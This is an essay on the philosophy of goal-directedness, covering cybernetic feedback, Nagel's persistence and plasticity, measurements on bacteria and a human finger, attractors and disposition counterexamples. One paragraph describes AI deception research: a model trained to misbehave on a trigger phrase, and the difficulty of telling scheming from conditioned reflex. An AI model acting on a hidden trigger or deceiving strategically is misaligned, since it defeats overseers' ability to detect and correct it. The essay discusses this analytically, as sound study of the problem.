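# Is goal-directedness a property of a system or an artefact of the observer's model?

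## The question, and what "depends on the observer" can mean

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour is organised towards bringing about some outcome. People describe animals, machines and companies this way every day, and biologists, engineers and AI researchers do so in technical work. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a description true. Goal-directedness could be a plain fact about the system, like its mass. It could be a fact about the system under one chosen description. Or the description could be a convenience for people who cannot follow the causes in detail.

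Teleology is the study of ends and purposes in nature. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), but the subject is much older. Aristotle counted the "final cause", the end for the sake of which a thing happens, among the four kinds of cause, and Descartes and his successors set out to explain nature without it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defended a notion of purpose that needed no cause acting backwards from the future. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor and places it at the foundation of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms.

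### Four systems and some conflicting verdicts

Four systems can serve as examples. A marble released at the rim of a bowl rolls back and forth until it settles at the bottom, and it returns there if nudged. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 °C. In the old mechanical kind, a strip of two metals bends as it warms, which breaks the heater's circuit, and straightens as it cools, which closes the circuit again. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off in a new random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so on average it moves towards higher concentrations. A language-model agent repairing a program consists of a language model, which produces text, and software that carries out the commands in that text and feeds the results back to the model. The agent reads an error report, edits a file, runs the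 tests, and edits again until the tests pass.

Researchers disagree even about whether the marble has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought it did not, and according to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, he added a condition to his definition to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, call the marble "minimally goal directed". Tugby, in *Teleology*, also asks why we should not grant it a low degree of goal-directedness, and he counts the thermostats in his home as arguably goal-directed. *A Matter of Time* (2026) is more cautious about machines because someone outside a non-living machine usually specifies its goal in advance, whereas an organism has its own continued existence at stake.

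Disciplines differ on whether a bacterium is goal-directed. Okasha reports that, for the biologist Ernst Mayr, a bacterium's movement has the goal of reaching an area of higher oxygen. In the study of animal behaviour, however, "goal-directed" often means that the behaviour results from a mental representation of the goal, and a bacterium presumably doesn't meet that standard.

Engineers readily call the program-repairer an agent, but *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people do when discussing humans. It is also hard to say what the program-repairer's goal would be. It could be to remove the fault, to make the tests pass, or to do what the user asked, and these goals diverge if one of the tests is wrong.

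Okasha notes that Nagel and Mayr both thought they knew which things have goals, apart from a few problem cases, and used those judgments as data for their theories. But such judgments vary so much that they look like poor data.

### Attributing a goal and having one

Whether a person calls a thermostat goal-directed is a separate question from whether it has a goal, since the person's reasons may have little to do with the thermostat. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA turned its users' sentences back into questions by simple pattern-matching, and people credited it with understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as evidence that such attributions can come from the observer's dispositions and not from the system's capacities. A system could also have goals that nobody attributes to it. If bacteria have goals, they had them long before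 anyone observed bacteria. The ELIZA effect shows only that people attribute such capacities too freely, so some systems may still have goals.

A related mistake is to confuse how people detect goals with what goals are. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved inner program guides it. Nagel objected that people judge goal-directedness from behaviour, without observing any such program. Okasha points out that this objection concerns how we tell whether something has a goal, while Mayr's claim was about what having a goal is. Mayr could still be right even if observers judge only from behaviour.

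The cyberneticians waver on whether purpose depends on an observer. Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", which implies an interpreter. They concede that the phrase is vague, but then insist that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact".

### Four answers

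What would have to change for the thermostat to stop having the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C?

On one view, whether a thermostat has a goal depends on the thermostat and its surroundings, not on the observer. Cutting the wire to the heater removes the goal, but replacing the engineer with a passer-by does not. Nagel's version, called the system-property view, holds that goal-directedness consists in objective features of a system's behaviour or causal organisation. The usual candidates are persistence (returning to a path towards an outcome after being pushed off it) and plasticity (reaching the same outcome from many starting points). Supporters of this view disagree about whether goals reduce to mechanism. Nagel thought that every statement about goals could be translated into mechanical terms, while Tugby argues that teleological properties are real and irreducible. Goals are independent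 of the observer on both accounts. Explaining them mechanically does not change this, just as explaining water as H₂O does not make water depend on chemists.

A property can also depend on the observer in the way velocity does. A passenger sitting in a train moves at 0 km/h relative to the carriage and at 100 km/h relative to the track. She has no speed independent of a reference frame, but once the frame is specified, her speed is not a matter of opinion. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency, which they define as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, works in this way. Their frame is a set of prior choices, such as where the system's boundary lies, which variables describe it and what counts as a meaningful goal. For example, a system that includes only the thermostat on the wall opens and closes a switch, while one that also includes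 the heater and the room holds a temperature.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of perspective and no longer an objective feature of a system. As it stands, the objection is too quick, since velocity also depends on the frame of reference and physicists measure it very precisely. But exact rules convert velocity from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically, so the comparison is not yet established.

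On a different view, the thermostat could lose its goal because somebody learned how it works. The physicist Carlo Rovelli comes close to this in *Agency in Physics* (2020), where he argues that to speak of agency is to describe events while ignoring some of their physical links. He counts a computer that controls a door as an agent, but reserves "independent agent" for a man who decides whether to open it, because we could reconstruct the computer's complex inner dynamics but not the man's, which are too complex. Rovelli does not extend this to goals. If we do, a system has a goal only for observers who cannot see its causal workings or cannot use them to predict it. Two people could then agree on the system's boundary and variables and still disagree about whether it has a goal, because one of them knows more physics.

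The remaining answer is that nothing needs to change, because the thermostat never had a goal. On this view, "the thermostat wants the room warmer" is the same kind of statement as "water seeks its own level". Okasha uses the term projectivist for this family of views, in which humans project goals onto the world. In the severe version, such talk is an anthropomorphic bias that science should drop. In the lenient version, it is literally false but worth keeping because it helps people think.

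Several well-known positions are hard to place among the four. Daniel Dennett holds that whether a system has a goal depends on how well its behaviour can be predicted by treating it as a rational agent. Some readers take him to be a realist about goals, and others think he treats them as useful fictions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively" because, they argue, a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and the modelling framework. That conclusion rules out identifying a goal from the system alone. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with velocity, because nobody chooses how well a given model fits a given system. The same answer also need not apply to every case. Someone may think that the bacterium really has a goal but that the marble has one only as a figure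 of speech.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Much of the literature is about whether goals are "intrinsic", which can mean either that a goal does not depend on an observer or that it is located inside the system. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the word in both senses within two pages. Their behaviouristic method leaves out an object's "intrinsic organization", meaning its inner structure. Yet they call a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that the purpose belongs to the machine's own performance and not to its user. They say a gun is not intrinsically purposeful, because a gunner can also fire it at random.

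In Babcock and McShea's account, only one of the two meanings applies. They argue that a physical field outside a goal-directed thing always directs it, as the earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle to the beach where it hatched. In one of their examples, dung beetles that could see the Milky Way rolled their dung away in straight lines, while beetles fitted with shields that hid the night sky lost their bearings. One may doubt that the goal itself is outside the beetle, since its nervous system plainly helps it use the stars to leave a dung pile. But if Babcock and McShea are right, goal-directedness is not located inside the system, yet it does not depend on anyone watching. Something can also be located inside a system and still depend on observers. The figure 20 on a thermostat's dial is part of the device, but it stands for 20 °C only among people who read it as Celsius.

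An argument against inner goals does not by itself show that goals depend on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and infer that an agent's internals need not fully encode its goal. That inference is reasonable, but in their example the cheese, not an observer, supplies the rest of the goal.

People can also cause a system's goal-directed behaviour. Tugby notes that a homing missile is goal-directed because someone programmed it and is in flight because someone launched it. Neither fact means that the missile's goal consists in what anyone thinks of it.

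### States, policies and interventions

A few formal terms make these disputes more exact. A *state* is a list of the values of all the variables that describe a system at one moment. For the marble, these variables are position and velocity; for the heated room, they are temperature and heater setting. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states over time. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that trajectories from a surrounding region approach and then do not leave. The marble's attractor is a single state, at rest at the bottom. The heated room's attractor is a small loop in which the temperature rises slightly above 20 °C, the heater turns off, the temperature falls slightly below 20 °C, and the heater turns on again.

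In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as transient attractors in an organism's interplay of sensing and moving. *A Matter of Time* cautions that a system can return to an attractor after a disturbance without anticipating anything, and so without agency in the strong sense.

In decision theory, a *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for preferred outcomes. A *policy* states what an agent does in each situation, or with what probability; π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. The best policy has the highest expected total reward,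 r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A mouse starts in the first square of a three-square corridor, with cheese worth a reward of 1 in the third square and a discount factor γ of 0.9. A mouse that always goes right reaches the cheese on its second move and earns 0.9. A mouse that chooses left or right by coin toss at every move, and stays put when it tries to go left from the first square, earns about 0.65 on average. The formalism does not determine which systems have goals, so this difference does not show that the first mouse wants the cheese and the second does not care. The marble can also be modelled as a Markov decision process, with a reward at the bottom and one available action in every state, and its only policy is trivially the best.

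A *causal model* is a set of variables with arrows for direct causal influence. For the thermostat, arrows run from the dial and the sensor to the heater, from the heater and the weather to the room's temperature, and from the room back to the sensor a moment later. An *intervention* sets one variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving the other arrows unchanged. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heater switches off and the room goes cold. The thermostat therefore regulates the temperature of its own sensor, and it regulates the room only as long as the two agree. Observation alone would not have revealed this, because the room and the sensor normally warm and cool together.

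Safety researchers face the same problem with AI systems, at higher stakes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to accomplish some outcome, so anyone who applies the label makes a claim about goals. Suppose developers have trained a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. It may be scheming, or it may have a conditioned reflex, and its response to the phrase fits both. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances and observing what the model does, but they still expect difficulty. With an animal, one can assume hunger or fear and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both beliefs and goals are in doubt, and there may be no fact about exactly which combination it has. If a system has goals regardless of the observer,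 a better detector could in principle settle such cases. If it has them only relative to a frame, the detector's result is incomplete until its makers state the frame. Smith and colleagues see more promise in software agents than in chatbots, because an agent edits files and runs programs, and researchers can observe when those actions contradict what it says.

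## Persistence and plasticity as marks of a goal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow began developing the system-property view in 1943. The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite developed it further in the early 1950s, and Nagel worked out the fullest version between the 1950s and the 1970s.

### Control by present error

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had been discredited mainly because people took it to mean that causes come after their effects. They explained it through negative feedback instead. A system has feedback when some of its output returns to it as input. Positive feedback adds to the original input signal, while negative feedback limits output that would otherwise overshoot the goal.

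A homing torpedo steers by the sound of a ship. If the sound comes from the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left, which reduces the difference between its heading and the ship's direction. Only present and recent events move the rudder. The collision has not happened and may never happen, so it cannot be one of the causes. We can still mention it when explaining the turn, because the torpedo's mechanism responds to how far the torpedo is from a course that would hit the ship.

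Feedback also explains a kind of failure. If a machine corrects its course too strongly, it overshoots, corrects again and overshoots further, until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to a part of the brain called the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

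Their essay is less clear about whether purpose always needs feedback. They say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but they also count a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour with feedback. Their phrase "signals from the goal" fits the torpedo but not the thermostat. A room that has not yet reached 20 °C cannot send a signal from its future state, so the thermostat compares its sensor with its dial instead. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, recall the philosopher Israel Scheffler's objection that people can also seek things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail, from which no feedback can come.

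### Matching responses to circumstances

Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offers an account that covers the snake. His problem, in words that the cybernetician Ross Ashby copied into a notebook reproduced on ashby.info (1952), was how "blind, stupid, and by inclination chaotic" atoms could take part in purpose-like activities. He answered with what he called directive correlation. A response and a circumstance are directively correlated, with respect to some later outcome, when three things hold:

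- An earlier event influences both the response and the circumstance.
- If that event had been different, within some range, both would have been different too.
- The two would still have matched in the way needed to bring about the outcome.

The frog's position just before the snake strikes influences both where the snake aims and where the frog is when the snake arrives. If the frog had been further to the left, the snake would have struck further to the left and still caught it. The strike therefore matches the frog's location because of an ordinary cause that precedes the catch.

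A heated room shows the same pattern. Suppose a heater keeps a room 20 degrees warmer than outside when it runs constantly, and about 10 degrees warmer when it runs half the time. To hold the room near 20 °C, the heater must run about a quarter of the time when it is 15 °C outside, half the time at 10 °C and three quarters of the time at 5 °C. A thermostat makes these adjustments because the weather changes the room's temperature, which switches the heater on and off. A heater on a timer might happen to run for the right amount of time at one outdoor temperature, but it would not adjust when the weather changed.

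In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), Braithwaite called behaviour plastic when a system can reach its goal from more than one set of circumstances, each leading to the goal through a chain of causes. Biologists had already described the phenomenon. E. S. Russell's rules for purposive activity in organisms, in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, include the observation that the end-state is "more constant than the method of reaching it". Russell also held that conditions limit such activity without determining it. Braithwaite accepted the constancy but did not think it required a gap in the chain of causes. On his account, we can predict that a cat will reach its kitten without knowing which route it will take, if we know that many routes would get it there. Such a prediction explains the cat's behaviour by its outcome, although every step on the route has an earlier cause.

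Plenty of goal-directed behaviour fails. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If we know goals only from past successes, it is hard to say why this cat is waiting for a mouse and not a bird. The obvious repair is to add that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out. But perhaps it would have chased a bird too, in which case the repair gives it two goals or a vaguer one. Tugby argues that the most obvious versions of this repair either face counterexamples or become empty.

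### Nagel's analysis of the parts

Nagel combined plasticity with persistence and asked how a system must be built to have both. In Tugby's fuller definition, persistence adds the requirement that the system itself make compensating changes that keep it on course within a certain range of disturbances. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome without those changes, so a gust that barely moves a heavy torpedo doesn't test its persistence.

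In Nagel's analysis, when a change in one part of a system or in its surroundings would take the system away from its goal, another part changes in a way that offsets the first change. According to *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024), his favourite example was an engine with a governor. In a steam engine, the governor is a pair of weights on a spinning shaft. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the weights drop and open the valve again.

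This shows whether a system reached the outcome by compensating or because nothing stood in its way, which a record of behaviour leaves open. To exclude cases such as the marble, Nagel required that the parts be able to vary independently of one another. However, his analysis has trouble with impossible goals. Lee and McShea report the philosopher Douglas Ehring's objection that Nagel requires a system to be capable of making the adjustments that achieve its goal, but nothing can achieve an impossible goal.

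Nagel considered two rival accounts, one based on intentions and one based on an inner program like Mayr's. The *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* points out that the program account is consistent with the system-property view, since a program may coordinate the parts. Nagel preferred to define goal-directedness by the coordination itself. This let him avoid specifically biological notions and words that already imply a purpose, and argue that explanations of goal-directed processes in biology have the same structure as explanations elsewhere. Tugby notes that the definition also makes goal-directedness a "here-and-now" property. A machine that came together by accident could have it, and a weapon could be organised to pursue victims its designer never intended.

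### Two simple scores

Both properties can be turned into fractions:

plasticity = starting states from which the system reaches the outcome ÷ starting states tried

persistence = disturbances after which the system returns to a path towards the outcome ÷ disturbances tried

In the heated room example, the street is at 5 °C. Every ten minutes, the room's temperature closes a tenth of the gap to 25 °C if the heater is on, or to 5 °C if it is off. The thermostat then switches the heater on if the room is below 20 °C and off otherwise. An analyst defines the outcome as the room settling between 18 and 22 °C, and tries five starting temperatures.

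| Starting temperature | Time to come within 18–22 °C |
|---|---|
| 5 °C | 100 minutes |
| 10 °C | 80 minutes |
| 15 °C | 40 minutes |
| 25 °C | 20 minutes |
| 30 °C | 40 minutes |

If the analyst allows two hours, plasticity is 5/5, or 1. If the analyst allows one hour, it is 3/5, or 0.6.

To measure persistence, the analyst lets the room settle and then permanently changes the outdoor temperature to 15, 10, 0, −5 or −10 °C. The thermostat compensates for the first three changes. At −5 °C the room falls to 15 °C even though the heater runs constantly, and at −10 °C the room falls to 10 °C. Persistence is therefore 3/5, or 0.6. An analyst in a city without frost might have left out the last two tests and reported a persistence of 1 for the same thermostat.

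The choice of outcome matters even more. Suppose the analyst had asked whether the room stays below 50 °C. The room would pass every test and score 1 on both measures, but so would a room with a broken thermostat or no heater at all. A high score means little until we know what would have happened without compensation. Tugby's definition of a disturbance includes this comparison. At 5 °C outside, the heater runs about three quarters of the time. If it kept running that much when the temperature outside rose to 15 °C, the room would climb to about 30 °C. The change in the weather therefore tests whether the system can hold 20 °C, but not whether it can stay below 50 °C, since the room would do that even without compensation.

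Two analysts who agree on the outcome, the deadline and the list of disturbances will get the same fractions, just as two observers who share a reference frame will measure the same velocity. But the thermostat does not determine which disturbances belong on the list. Nagel saw this difficulty. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he responded to the claim that living systems are fundamentally goal-directed by asking whether we can identify such systems, and he left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis or depends on one's perspective and assumptions.

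### Measuring bacteria and a human finger

Lee and McShea applied the two ideas to real data. They didn't use the simple fraction for plasticity, because a point wandering at random along a line or across a plane will eventually reach any goal if nothing confines or repels it. Given unlimited time, even aimless movement would score 1. They asked instead how much longer the path becomes as the starting point moves further from the goal. They plotted path length against starting distance and fitted a straight line with slope S. Their measure of plasticity is

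Q = 1/S

A system that always heads straight for its goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If every extra centimetre of distance adds two centimetres of path, plasticity is 0.5.

For persistence they counted moves. If G of a system's N moves bring it closer to the goal, and a randomly moving system would get closer with probability R, then

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

Persistence is 0 when a system's movement towards the goal is no better than chance and 1 when every move brings it closer. The formula can be applied without disturbing the system. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance only moves the system to a new point, so it is enough to measure the system's tendency to move towards the goal from any point.

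Their first subject was *E. coli* in a narrow channel, with a chemical attractant that became more concentrated towards one end. They used recordings from the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology, noted each bacterium's position every half second, and counted a move as good if it went up the gradient. In one typical stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were good, or 52.3 per cent, so the bacteria went the wrong way almost half the time. Since chance would give 50 per cent, persistence was (0.523 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.045. Values were similar in most of the channel.

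Measuring plasticity required a finishing line across the channel, which was placed arbitrarily at 300 units from the end with the most attractant. The slope was 1.401 and plasticity was 0.714. Moving the line to 100 units from that end raised the slope to 1.994 and lowered plasticity to 0.502.

Their second subject was a person looking for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. In each of 40 trials, with the source in different places, the person moved one finger from the centre of a grid along its lines until it reached the source. R varied because the edges of the plate and the rule about following the lines affected which moves were possible. Between three and four grid units from the source, 85 of 120 moves were good, against 44 per cent expected by chance, which gives a persistence of 0.48. Plasticity was only 0.176, because each extra unit of distance added more than five units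 to the path.

On average, the person first felt the heat about four units away. Further out, persistence was lower but still mostly above zero, even though the finger could not feel any heat. Lee and McShea suggest that the person avoided the edges and searched parts of the plate they had not yet covered. Their value for R accounted for the physical edge but not for this strategy, so some of what they scored as heat-seeking was systematic search.

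### Degrees and components

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. The bacteria had low persistence and fairly high plasticity, while the person had the reverse.

The results fit well with the idea that goal-directedness comes in degrees, since the person's persistence changed with distance from the source. They do not establish it, because a measure that can take any value between 0 and 1 will nearly always give intermediate values, whatever it measures. A quantity that varies continuously can also have a threshold, as body temperature does for fever. Lee and McShea accept that some threshold of persistence, or some combination of persistence and plasticity, may turn out to be what makes a system goal-directed.

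The evidence for independent components is weaker. If a walker on a line takes steps of equal length, each towards the goal with probability p, the walker gets closer by an average of 2p − 1 step lengths per step. A journey of d step lengths therefore takes d/(2p − 1) steps on average. The slope is 1/(2p − 1), and plasticity is 2p − 1. Persistence, with R at 0.5, is also 2p − 1. The two measures are therefore equal for this walker, at least if we use average path lengths instead of the medians that Lee and McShea used.

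Persistence and plasticity are distinct in principle, because one can be high while the other is low when steps differ in length. Lee and McShea imagine one person who zigzags finely towards a goal, nearly always getting slightly closer, and another who mostly drifts but occasionally makes a long dash straight for it. The first has high persistence and low plasticity, and the second has the reverse.

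It is doubtful that the bacteria show this. With a persistence of 0.04 and equal steps, we would expect a plasticity of about 0.04, not 0.5 or 0.7. Longer runs up the gradient may explain part of the gap. But Lee and McShea measured plasticity only on bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, which left out the ones that wandered. This seems likely to bias the slope, although they see no reason why it should. A bacterium that starts further away has more time to get lost, so the exclusions should shorten the recorded paths most at long distances and make plasticity look higher. Comparing the bacteria with the person does not help much either, since Lee and McShea warn against reading much into differences between such dissimilar experiments.

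### What the measurements take for granted

Lee and McShea designed their measures of persistence and plasticity for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They set no score above which a system qualifies, and they do not claim to have a test for goals. The person using the measures must know where the goal is and which other influences to discount. If a bacterium responds to both light and food, someone measuring its pursuit of food must discount the effect of light, and vice versa. Lee and McShea say that this correction depends on our interests.

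The recordings can still count against a proposed goal. Suppose someone claimed that the bacteria were trying to reach the end of the channel where there is least attractant. The same 26,303 moves would then give a persistence of about −0.045, and a consistent negative score across most of the channel would be good evidence against the claim. The observer's choices did not produce that bias in the bacteria's movements.

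However, we cannot identify a single goal from the recordings. For bacteria that start beyond both finishing lines, each move up the gradient brings them closer to both, so their persistence is the same whichever line we call the goal. We also cannot determine from the recordings how to describe what the bacteria were seeking. The attractant, MeAsp, is a compound that *E. coli* cannot metabolise. We could say that the bacteria were seeking food and were fooled, or that they were seeking MeAsp and were finding it, and their scores would be identical.

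## Systems that persist or adjust without seeming to have a goal

Persistence and plasticity are common in systems that few people would describe as seeking anything. The entry *Attractors* in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, gives the example of a pendulum, which comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts. If someone knocks it, it swings and then comes to rest there again. The marble does the same at the bottom of its bowl. Given enough time, and nudges too weak to throw it out, the marble scores 1 on both simple fractions, whereas the thermostat scored only 0.6 for persistence. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. He thinks we can readily distinguish a woodpecker hunting for grubs from a pendulum returning to rest, so a definition that groups them together must have left something out.

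A chemical buffer, a solution that resists changes in acidity, is a harder case. If a chemist dissolves 0.1 moles each of acetic acid and sodium acetate in a litre of water, the pH is about 4.76. Adding 0.01 moles of hydrochloric acid lowers it only to about 4.67, because acetate ions bind nearly all the added hydrogen ions. The same amount of acid would lower the pH of a litre of pure water from 7 to 2. The chemist can also reach a pH of about 4.76 from a different starting point, by adding 0.1 moles of sodium hydroxide to 0.2 moles of acetic acid. Even Tugby's stricter definition of persistence does not exclude the buffer, because the binding of hydrogen ions is a compensating change without which the pH would have fallen much further. Yet it sounds odd to say that the buffer is trying to keep its pH at 4.76.

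According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel pointed out that classical mechanics can be correctly formulated in teleological language by means of extremal principles. An extremal principle identifies the path a thing takes as the one that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible. In optics, for example, a ray of light passing from air into water takes the path that needs the least time. Nagel used this point to argue against the claim that teleological explanation belongs specially to biology. But if we can describe even a ray of light in teleological language, then our being able to describe a system that way is poor evidence that it has a goal.

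The definition also excludes some systems that seem to have goals. A machine that corrects its course too strongly may overshoot its target every time, and a knight may spend his life looking for the Holy Grail. Neither reaches the outcome from any starting point, as the definition requires. A better definition would exclude the pendulum but include both of these cases.

### Independent variables

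Nagel excluded the marble by requiring that the variables that control the outcome be independent of one another. The marble's variables are its distance from the bottom and the force pushing it back. Gravity and the shape of the bowl determine the force at each distance, so the marble is never high on the left side with a force pushing it further up. The thermostat's variables are the room's temperature and the heater's setting, and a room can be cold with the heater off. Temperature and heating go together only because someone connected them, and that person could have wired the heater to come on when the room was warm.

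The condition classifies the thermostat and the marble as Nagel wanted, but the result depends on what we hold fixed. Once the electrician has finished, the temperature determines the heater's setting by physical law, just as the marble's position determines the force on it. The thermostat meets the condition only because we imagined different wiring. If we may also imagine a different bowl, such as an upside-down one in which a marble displaced to the left rolls further left, the marble meets the condition too.

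Nagel could reply that the thermostat is a separate part, since we can remove it and still have a room that warms and cools and a heater that heats. If we remove the bowl, no force pushes the marble back towards a particular spot. This difference in how the two systems are built does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it doesn't settle the case of the buffer. A chemist can leave out the acetate and still have water to which acid can be added, which makes the acetate look like a separate regulator. Yet the acetate binds hydrogen ions by a simple chemical law, and Nagel meant to exclude systems that merely follow such laws.

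### Attractors that need energy

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. Unlike a system at equilibrium, a system far from equilibrium needs a continual flow of energy or matter to stay as it is. The states from which a system moves towards an attractor make up the attractor's basin of attraction. As long as a disturbance leaves the system inside this basin, its ordinary dynamics bring it back to the attractor.

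The energy condition is the main reason for not counting the marble as goal-directed. Elsewhere, Principia Cybernetica Web describes a goal as a set of acceptable states, such as a body temperature of roughly 35 to 40 °C, or, more generally, as a gradient that assigns each state a degree of value or preference. The marble's height in the bowl also defines a gradient, and the marble moves down it, so without a further condition we could say that the marble prefers lower positions.

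The marble, the pendulum and the buffer all end up at equilibrium, so Heylighen's condition excludes them. The heated room meets the condition because it stays warmer than the street only while the heater uses fuel or electricity. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, which describes a research project at Heylighen's university in Brussels, also lists thermostats among the systems that achieve goals.

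But a heater with no thermostat passes too. Suppose it runs at half power and keeps the room 10 degrees warmer than the street. When the street is at 5 °C, the room settles at 15 °C whether it starts at 0 °C or 30 °C. If someone opens a window for a few minutes and then shuts it, the room returns to 15 °C, because it loses heat faster the warmer it is. The 15 °C state is a far-from-equilibrium attractor, but nothing in the room regulates the temperature.

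Heylighen mentions a "necessary degree of resilience", which suggests a reply. Neither the plain heater nor the heater on a timer adjusts to a lasting change in the weather, but the thermostat does. In that case the thermostat differs from the heaters in the range of disturbances it can withstand, and someone has to decide how wide that range must be.

The condition may also exclude too much. One kind of novelty box has a single switch on its lid. When someone turns the switch on, a mechanical arm comes out, turns it off and goes back inside. The box seems about as goal-directed as a thermostat, but it returns to a state in which it does nothing and no current flows.

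### Goals that nothing reaches

Neither repair explains failed goals. On a very cold night the thermostat cannot bring the room to 20 °C, but we don't conclude that its goal has changed. Tugby compares this problem with an older one about dispositions, which are tendencies a thing can have without ever showing them, as a glass can be fragile and never break. Philosophers tried to define a fragile glass as one that would break if struck. Similarly, the cat at the mousehole is after a mouse if it would have caught one that came out.

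Such definitions face three kinds of counterexample, and each has a counterpart in the thermostat.

- A *fink* removes the disposition just when it is about to show itself. In Tugby's example, the cat's owner offers it salmon at the moment the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. A thermostat has a fink if a brittle contact inside it will snap as soon as the room cools.
- An *antidote* leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. Tugby imagines a bird of prey that keeps missing because its prey cast confusing shadows. An open window in winter can do the same to a working thermostat.
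- A *mimicker* produces the effect without the disposition. The philosopher David Lewis described a styrofoam dish that is not fragile, but that makes a noise when struck which so annoys someone nearby that he tears it apart. A room with a dead thermostat will likewise return to 20 °C if a caretaker lights the stove whenever it gets cold.

Lewis dealt with finks by requiring that the thing keep the internal properties on which its disposition depends. This doesn't help with antidotes, which leave those properties unchanged. The claim that the outcome would occur unless something interfered is trivially true if "interference" means anything that prevents the outcome. Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would show it in a suitable proportion of cases. Tugby considers this more promising, although it too has critics. The proposal is very close to the persistence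 fraction, and it leaves open the same questions of which cases to include and what proportion is enough.

Tugby explores reversing the order of explanation, so that goal-directedness is a real power of the system and explains how the system would behave. A power is directed at its result even if the result never happens, so failed goals are no longer puzzling. Philosophers who believe in powers disagree about what this directedness is. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. Others treat it as a relation between properties, or as a teleological fact with no further explanation.

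We can identify a thermostat's unreached goal without settling that dispute. Suppose someone turns the dial to 40 °C while the street is at 5 °C. The heater can make the room at most 20 degrees warmer than the street, so the room stops at 25 °C and the heater never turns off. From this behaviour alone, the goal could be 40 °C or as much warmth as possible. But if we hold a candle near the sensor, the heater switches off when the sensor reaches 40 °C. The wiring therefore determines what the thermostat is set to do, even though the room never reaches that temperature. Tugby could accept this, since he allows that the power of the whole may depend on simpler powers in its parts. The cat may be a harder case only because we know less about its nervous system than about a thermostat's wiring.

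Appealing to powers does not help exclude the marble, because the marble has a power to reach the bottom from many positions. Tugby says that if we set a low threshold for plasticity and persistence, most or even all powers might count as goal-directed. He also admits that it is unclear whether a theory based on powers can accommodate impossible goals.

Separating two kinds of goal-directedness helps with the problems of impossible goals and missing objects. Implicit goal-directedness depends only on causes and dynamics, while explicit goal-directedness requires the system to represent its goal. The implicit kind is enough for a thermostat. The knight searching for the Grail needs the explicit kind, because his travels might look the same if he were searching for some other lost cup, and no real Grail exists to test him with. A causal theory can therefore be right about thermostats even if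 it cannot explain the knight.

We still need to say what makes a set of causes implicitly goal-directed. Leading to the same result from different starting points is not enough, since the marble does that. We could require several coordinated processes to produce the result, as when sweating and shivering keep body temperature steady. Heylighen lists something similar, "concerted action", among the marks of goal-directedness. The marble would fail this test, but so would a thermostat that controls only a heater.

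### Guidance from a surrounding field

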